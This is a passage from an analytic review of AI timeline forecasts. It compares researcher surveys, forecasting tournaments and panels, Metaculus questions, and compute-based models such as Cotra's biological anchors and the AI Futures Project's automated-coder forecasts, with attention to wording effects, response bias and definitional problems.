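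The 2047 and 2073 dates come from the same researchers' answers. The later date results largely from giving the question about occupations as much weight as the one about tasks, so it isn't a correction of the earlier one. Adamczewski combined the two questions because papers tended to report only one of them. Of seven papers that cited one of the survey's two medians, six gave only HLMI and none gave only FAOL, so most readers never learned that the same survey had also produced a date seventy years later. That is a real problem, but a combined median, like the 24 years in the invented example, can land on a date that fits neither set of answers.

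Adamczewski's most useful change was to show how much researchers disagree. The band around the combined curve in the published graph shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not the range of expert opinion. It is narrow because so many people replied. Asked for the chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave less than 1%, and the middle half ranged from 1% to 60%. Instead of a single median year, Adamczewski would prefer people to say that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103.

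AI researchers don't seem to know how much they disagree about the timing of HLMI. An earlier version of the survey paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reports how much respondents thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher on this question. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

### Years or probabilities, tasks or jobs

One version of the timing question asked for the probability that HLMI would arrive within a given number of years, and the other asked for the number of years until HLMI reached a given probability. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should give the same forecast in either version. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so any large difference between the two groups has to come from how the question was asked. Adamczewski's tables give the median answers before any curve-fitting.

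| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a fixed number of years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Respondents who named a year put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 20 years away, while those who named a probability put it 40 years away. After curve-fitting, the figures are 17 and 34 years, still a factor of two. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022, and it also appears for individual jobs. When Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Only about 15% of the respondents asked to name the 50% year chose one that late.

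Researchers give earlier forecasts when asked for the year by which human-level AI has a 90% chance of arriving than when asked for the chance that it arrives within ten years. One plausible cause is that the first question assumes such a year exists and nudges people to name one they can imagine, while the second makes it easy to enter a small number and move on. Nobody knows which question gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally.

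The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is far bigger, at 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this gap the weirdest part of the survey and asked whether researchers really expected AI to do everything better than people and then sit idle for several generations.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, but they list several possible causes. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who expected a war or a ban could have factored that into their FAOL answers alone. When the group tested the questions, some people seemed to think of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work. Some may also have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, despite the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

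The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. They therefore answered the FAOL question just after thinking of the hardest case they could. Nothing similar preceded the HLMI question, and "every task" is easy to skim over. If this explains the difference between the two forecasts, respondents gave an earlier date for HLMI than they would have if they had considered the hardest tasks. The jobs they most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, fields close to their own, followed by the sciences.

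With effects this large, 2047 is not a very reliable estimate. The shift toward earlier dates since 2022 is more reliable, because the wording stayed almost the same. Even the version of the question that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years that both versions combined gave in 2022.

### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 didn't take the survey. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results are biased, and a large sample doesn't correct this. Critics argue that people worried about advanced AI might have been more likely to reply, because the organisers have connections to the AI safety community and their funders include Open Philanthropy.

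In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace answers these criticisms. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part. Some people left as soon as they opened the survey, but only about 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none of them. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about human extinction. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, and none of them consistently changed the response rate. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, so enthusiasts for the topic can't have made up much of the sample.

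In Grace's survey, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This is the survey's best evidence and a good reply to anyone who thinks that worried researchers produced the 5% figure, but it doesn't test the forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

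The best-documented response bias probably made the median date slightly later than a representative sample would have given. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others, but they were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their underrepresentation can't have changed the median much.

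Grace concedes that her group could do more to measure how far non-respondents' views differ, for instance by paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents give different answers. Her survey's 15% response rate is respectable by the standards of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues' 2025 survey of AI researchers had 53% more respondents but a response rate of 4%. Question wording is probably a bigger problem for the forecast dates than non-response. Non-respondents would have to hold very different views from respondents to move the median as much as switching between asking for years and asking for probabilities does.

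A more basic doubt is whether AI researchers are the right people to ask, since they know the technology but don't practise forecasting. Averaging many poor guesses can still produce a good one if the errors are independent and cancel out. But researchers read the same papers and all saw the launch of ChatGPT, so their errors are probably correlated.

### What researchers say about the pace

Asking researchers about past progress has an advantage over asking them for dates, because they saw that progress first-hand. Robin Hanson, an economist, tried this informally from about 2012. He asked around ten experts how far their own subfield had come in the previous 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At 10% every 20 years, the full distance would take 200 years, far longer than researchers estimate when asked directly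 for a date. Hanson also asked whether progress was speeding up, and only one of the six people who answered had seen any acceleration.

Six people are too few to settle the question, and larger surveys have found the opposite. Since 2016, Grace and colleagues have asked respondents whether their area of AI progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it.

| Survey | Faster in the second half | Faster in the first half |
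| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% |

Grace and colleagues take this to suggest that AI progress has accelerated over the respondents' careers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in the area, so the typical comparison was between two consecutive periods of two and a half years. Recent advances are also easier to remember, and researchers early in their careers understand enough to appreciate advances only in the second half of that time.

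The word "faster" is also ambiguous. Steady exponential growth brings a bigger gain each year, so a researcher who thinks in absolute gains would report faster progress in the second half even if the doubling time stayed the same. The majority's answer is therefore weak evidence about whether doubling times are shrinking. The boom in language models is also hard to see in these figures, since the share reporting faster progress was highest in 2016.

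Larger surveys also failed to reproduce Hanson's estimate of 200 years. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what share of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they began working in it. Someone who has worked for five years and says 20% implies another 20 years at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Much of the gap with Hanson's estimate may exist because the two groups were looking back at different periods. Hanson's experts were judging two decades that were mostly over before neural networks took off, while many of the 2023 respondents had only worked in the field since then.

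The 2023 respondents also estimated, for each of five inputs, how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with only half as much of that input. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and less effort by researchers or less progress in algorithms the least. If they are right, adding many more AI researchers without more computing power might speed up progress less than expected. But suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues think some of them misunderstood the question.

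Taken at face value, the median survey answers imply that the takeoff after human-level AI would probably last more than two years and quite possibly decades. Grace and colleagues described the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this was broadly correct. The median answers to more specific questions were more cautious about the short run. They gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance after thirty years. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the figures were 10% after two years and 60% after thirty.

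In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". They didn't ask directly whether speed was more worrying than the date. The answers split almost evenly: 5% chose much slower progress, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. Only 35% chose a slower pace, even though they were asked to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes a common objection to slowing down, that a less careful rival would pull ahead.

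Opinion may have shifted since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The comparison with 2023 is loose, because stopping wasn't an option in the earlier survey, and a researcher could want the most advanced laboratories to slow down while wanting the rest of the field to speed up.

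## Forecasting panels, prediction sites and the public

The AI researchers in Grace's surveys mostly answered once, for a flat fee that did not depend on their accuracy. Forecasting panels and prediction sites try to improve on this. They ask people the same question repeatedly to track changes of opinion, and they define beforehand what will count as the event. They also recruit people with good forecasting records, or reward those whose forecasts turn out well.

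These methods suit elections and inflation, where the outcome is known within a year or so. Nobody can score a forecast for 2060 until then, so organisers have had to invent substitutes, one of which led a research group to misreport its results.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophes and the technologies that might cause them. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions about the distant future, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The hope is that forecasters will find it easiest to predict a careful group's answer by working out the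 right one.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports forecasts on two questions about human-level AI. For the first, forecasters estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Relying on his judgment avoids the need to define AGI, but it makes the forecast partly a guess about Bostrom. For the second, they predicted the year of the first "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from 100 hours of play.

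| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year for advanced AI (5% and 95% years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035, 2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029, 2097) |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029, 2100) |

These figures come from small groups. About 30 superforecasters answered each question, along with 12 to 24 experts, some of whom specialised in nuclear or biological risks. Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom. After discussion during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to that question had shrunk by 42%, while the AI experts' spread had tripled, though one person changing their answer could cause that in a group of five.

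The participants were not very consistent. When the institute surveyed them afterwards, without teams or rewards, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, well below the 20.5% that superforecasters had earlier given for 2050. Some of the drop is due to a new definition of AGI, which now meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that changed the world as much. The answers about economic growth were also inconsistent, and in a way that no definition explains. The median expert gave a 16% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year up to 2070, but only a 10% chance that it would do so by 2100, even though the longer period includes the shorter one.

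The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, while the tournament's superforecasters had given 1%. Samotsvety's definition of AGI was demanding, since it required the AI to pass a Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. Forecasters with good records on short political questions evidently can still disagree widely about AI. Todd found that superforecasters later underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026 by more than AI experts did.

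### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the institute's next project, a monthly survey of opinion known as LEAP, which began in June 2025 and should run for three years. The panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

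The experts disagreed a great deal, but their professions, such as economist or industry employee, didn't predict who would be sceptical and who enthusiastic. In the first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in only 32, not many more than chance would produce.

The institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They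 then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. There is a 20% chance that it arrives later or never, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is lower than the conditional one.

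| By the end of | Experts' chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The last column is the middle one multiplied by 0.8, which is approximate because it combines median answers to separate questions. On these figures the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, ten years after the 2047 that Grace and colleagues reported for HLMI. That is odd, because HLMI ought to be harder to achieve, since it includes physical tasks and must be cheaper than human workers. Some of the difference may come from how each group combined its answers. But there is no sign in the LEAP results that a carefully chosen panel expects AGI sooner than the researchers in the big survey did.

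A footnote in the same summary describes AGI differently, as the first commercial system to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so a reader who relied on the footnote would think the panel had forecast a more capable system than it did.

The panel's superforecasters seem to expect AGI much sooner than those in the 2022 tournament did. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050, while in 2026 the panel's gave roughly a 40% chance by 2047. Superforecasters also used to expect AGI much later than experts did, but no longer do. The comparison is rough because the definitions of AGI differ.

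LEAP's main strength is that it can ask the same people the same question twice. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 on the scale is the technology of a decade (such as credit cards) and level 8 that of a century (such as electricity). Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals' ratings barely changed, though about 15% raised theirs by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

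LEAP has not repeated its AGI question since. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about risks, and the tenth, in June and July, was about benefits. Panelists' forecasts of near-term progress have sometimes been too low. In the survey for the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a 2030 score on a hard programming benchmark that an OpenAI model reached soon after the survey closed.

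### A vote share reported as a probability

In its first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

The institute had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. One panelist might be certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which 30% of the panel will call rapid. Another might see a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 30%, although the first sees no chance of unmistakably rapid progress.

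One of the report's authors at first defended the wording, arguing that a panel's later judgement is a reasonable way to settle a question with no objective answer. The blogger titotal then persuaded the institute that this didn't make a vote share a probability. By early December 2025 it had corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question also relies on the panel's future opinion, but it avoids this error because panelists estimate the probability that a majority will agree.

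The correction doesn't address critics' second complaint, that panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option to choose. That scenario already includes AI that can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher. The author replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that some panelists believed AI had already reached the slow scenario.

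Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) made a related complaint about LEAP's fifth wave, that the institute's short summary lost the nuance of superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is still worth checking the full question before quoting LEAP.

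The institute has since used slow and rapid scenarios to study the effects of speed. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked how likely an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years is. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt.

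This gives some support for worrying about speed, but it doesn't separate speed from the date, because the rapid scenario also has AI arriving early, matching or surpassing the best humans by 2030. Experts also expected rapid progress to bring larger benefits. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert put US life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

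### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. The site combines the forecasts and scores them once the outcomes are known. Its two best-known AI questions date from 2020, and journalists often quote the answers as the definitive forecast for AGI.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked about a single system that could pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, beat three-quarters of students on the maths section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a higher standard. That system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send images and audio and try hard to show that it is a machine. It also needs broad knowledge,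 programming skill and enough robotic ability to assemble a model car.

In early 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 2050. It later fell to October 2042 and, about a year after that, to January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The median forecast in 2020 was that general AI was about 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

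| Forecast made | Weakly general AI, median | General AI, median | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| First half of 2026 | June 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

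Most of the fall in Metaculus's median forecast for weakly general AI came before ChatGPT's release. By the end of October 2022 the median had already moved earlier by 22 years, while the researchers in Grace's survey that summer had hardly changed their forecast since 2016. Either Metaculus users noticed signs of progress sooner than the researchers did, or they were quicker to get excited about them.

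During 2025 the forecasts moved later again. In February, Metaculus users gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026 and 50% by April 2030. By late October the median was June 2033. Time passing without AGI probably explains no more than a year and a half of this three-year shift, and the rest must reflect changed minds or new forecasters. By mid-2026 the median had returned to late 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and 75% by October 2036. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, found the same reversal among individual forecasters. Most moved their forecasts later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. A forecast that swings by three years and back within about 18 months is closely tied to the news, so its latest monthly changes deserve little weight.

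The written rules make it possible to settle these questions, but they also make the questions less relevant to what most people want to know. The question on weakly general AI was still open in mid-2026, long after AI had surpassed SAT-level mathematics, because its resolution depends partly on formalities. The rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and models trained on much of the internet almost certainly exceed that limit. Someone also has to show one system passing every test, including the Atari game, and no AI company has much commercial reason to do so.

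The general AI question may be too strict because it includes robotics. 80,000 Hours points out that robotics is lagging, so an AI could do most remote office work years before it met the standard. Such a system could transform the economy while still failing one of the tests. But neither question requires a system to complete weeks-long projects, learn a job as it goes, or do useful AI research, and neither limits its cost, so a system could also pass every test and change the economy very little.

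Metaculus users have also forecast the speed of progress more directly. In mid-2026 their median gap between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months, with quartiles of about 8 months and almost ten years. Adding that gap to September 2027, their median for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their median for general AI. That order would be strange, but medians don't strictly add up this way, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. The robotics requirement for general AI may account for the rest of the discrepancy, if forecasters expect that the first superintelligence won't be able to build a model car.

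Forecasts of advanced AI are not fully independent, and some of the agreement between them comes from forecasters reading one another's work. The tournament's criteria for advanced AI overlap with those on Metaculus, and some tournament teams discussed the Metaculus forecasts, which they considered too optimistic. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus rules. This overlap weakens the argument by Sarma and colleagues that the move toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods, including surveys and forecasting sites.

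### What the public expects, and what it wants

Few pollsters have asked the public when human-level AI will arrive. Walsh did in 2017, and the non-experts expected it much sooner than the AI experts did. In the first three waves of LEAP, by contrast, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The institute draws its public sample largely from keen participants in earlier studies and weights the answers to match the US population.

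In the spring 2026 wave, the median member of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. On Silver's scale of importance, the public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25 over nine months. Walsh's sample and LEAP's are too different to show that the public has changed its mind since 2017, but the newer data don't support the idea that ordinary people expect AI to improve faster than experts do.

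Even so, most US adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. People can expect slow progress and still find it too fast, because they judge the pace they see against the pace they want. For example, a member of the public who expects AI to improve by six units a year but would prefer three will find it too fast, while an expert who expects ten and would welcome twelve will not.

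LEAP's results suggest why the public might prefer a slower pace, since people who expect modest benefits from AI have little reason to hurry. In spring 2026, 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Only 36.9% of the public thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, while 39% thought it would make them worse. Two-thirds expected it to damage people's ability to form meaningful relationships, though experts agreed on this point.

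In the ninth wave, the public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The groups most hopeful about AI's overall effect were thus also the most inclined to expect a serious accident, so fear of disaster explains less of the public's concern about AI's speed than one might expect. Experts and superforecasters may think the benefits are worth the risk, while the public, which expects less benefit and thinks an accident less likely, sees AI spreading through work and daily life with little gain. People who say AI is developing too fast may also be thinking of how quickly employers and schools are adopting it, which can feel rapid even to someone who thinks human-level AI is decades away.

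## Model-based forecasts and the forecasters who revised them

Panelists and survey respondents mostly give a date without showing how they reached it. Some forecasters instead calculate a date from stated quantities, such as the price of computing or the rate at which AI improves. Many of those quantities are still guesses, so the date isn't necessarily more accurate. But when such a forecast goes wrong, readers can look for the guess that caused the error, and in the best-known case they found it.

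### Biological anchors

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher there, to work out in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research.

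Cotra compared the computation needed to train such a system with the computation a developer could afford each year. Scott Alexander goes through the steps in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs. Nobody knew how many FLOPs human-level AI would need, so Cotra took several guesses from biology. Some start from the computing power of the human brain and add more if the AI has to learn from tasks that last weeks or years instead of seconds. The most extreme guess counts the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution. She weighted the guesses and combined them into a range of possible requirements.

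Cotra then projected how much a developer would spend on its largest training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how efficiently algorithms would use it. Multiplying them gives the effective computation available each year:

effective computation = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Transformative AI becomes possible in the first year that a developer can afford the computation needed to train it. The estimate of that computation is a range, so the forecast is a range of dates. The chance of arrival by 2040, for example, depends on how much of the computation range a developer could afford by then.

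Suppose the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve powers of ten more than GPT-3 used. If effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Alexander attributes to Cotra's assumptions, it reaches that level in 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years, which gives 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI later estimated from real data, it takes under 12 years, which gives about 2032. Cotra's own median was about 2050, partly because she expected spending growth to slow.

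Most of Cotra's error was in algorithmic efficiency. She assumed it would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's figure is 200%, a tripling each year. Her main source was a 2020 paper on how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time because she thought a narrow benchmark would exaggerate progress towards general AI. Later research suggested that the benchmark understated progress, because image classification was an easy task with few savings left to find, while the most advanced systems still had plenty. Cotra had warned in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

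In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in her 2020 forecast) and 60% by 2050. The main reason for the change was that she now thought AI would only need to automate most AI research to be transformative, since that would soon produce AI that could do everything else. This also reduced the computation needed for training, because an AI can learn to program from short tasks. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. That equals about eight years of falling hardware prices on her original trend, but less than two years of growth in effective computation at 3.6-fold a year.

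Others have since updated the model. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. (Alexander gives 2053 as the original date, slightly later than Cotra does.) In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030.

Alexander says Cotra's date was about twenty years too late, but human-level AI hasn't arrived yet, so he is comparing that date with other people's current forecasts. He also co-wrote a well-known scenario in which human-level AI arrives in 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge. The error in the growth rates is better established, because Epoch AI could check them against data.

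### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole method. He thought the biological guesses were of little use for estimating what an AI would need, and expected researchers to discover a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods would only work in the 2050s, people would have decades to find better ones. Alexander replied that no such discovery had happened yet and that progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. He also found that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest largely cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized system that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the date.

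The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model looked complicated but depended on one or two inputs. He mainly criticised the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. That criticism now looks misplaced, but he also noticed how little evidence Cotra had for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected that she used single values for uncertain trends, which made the forecast too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today.

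Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms. He argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method's value lay in setting limits on plausible dates. This is a reasonable use for a rough calculation, but limits are only useful if they are wide enough, and Hobbhahn's objection applies to them too.

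### The AI Futures Project's model

The work of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, centers on Cotra's later idea that automating AI research is what matters. Its scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes AI companies automating first their programming and then their research, with superintelligence following soon after. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

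The group forecasts several milestones, and much of the confusion about its dates comes from mixing them up.

| Milestone | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
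| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks (what the group means by AGI) |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks |

In the group's model, research effort is the number of experiments a company can run multiplied by its "research taste", or skill at choosing which ones to run. Better AI increases both. The effort improves software efficiency, *S*, which is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computation:

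growth rate of *S* = research effort ÷ *S*^β

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, a company that has doubled its software efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep the same growth rate. Growth accelerates, even without new chips, if the better AI supplies more than twice the effort, and slows if it supplies less.

The model's many other details may not matter much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built a simpler version, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026). Its predicted date depended most on β and on how quickly automation spreads through research tasks as AI improves. The other inputs had modest effects.

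AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) used METR's measurements of time horizon to estimate when AI would fully automate programming. Its estimate was three to five years later than that of the group's previous model. A large part of the change came from expecting less help from AI before that point. The method's weakness is that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to fully automate programming.

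In August 2026 the group added forecasts from company revenue and from "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, illustrate the second with a simple formula. They subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all, and assume that the remainder doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

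months to wait = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated coder arrives |
| --- | --- |
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | early 2030 |
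| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Of the three inputs, the uplift needed for an automated coder is the hardest to check, but it matters least. The evidence for the other two is mixed. An uplift of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The Anthropic employees' answers had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo chose five months after allowing for an unusually strong model and other researchers' opinions.

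The full model lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more of the work, so it can give earlier dates. The three authors combined the methods and then adjusted the results for what they thought the model left out.

| Forecaster | Automated coder, 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
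| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their 10% dates are within five months of one another, but their 90% dates span forty years. All three agree that companies could soon automate programming, but Lifland gives much more weight to the chance that something will delay this. He wanted to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, after being right to distrust its predecessor.

Kokotajlo became more confident because the three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for all of them. The group acknowledges in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it may have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views, though its members mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

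### How Kokotajlo's dates moved

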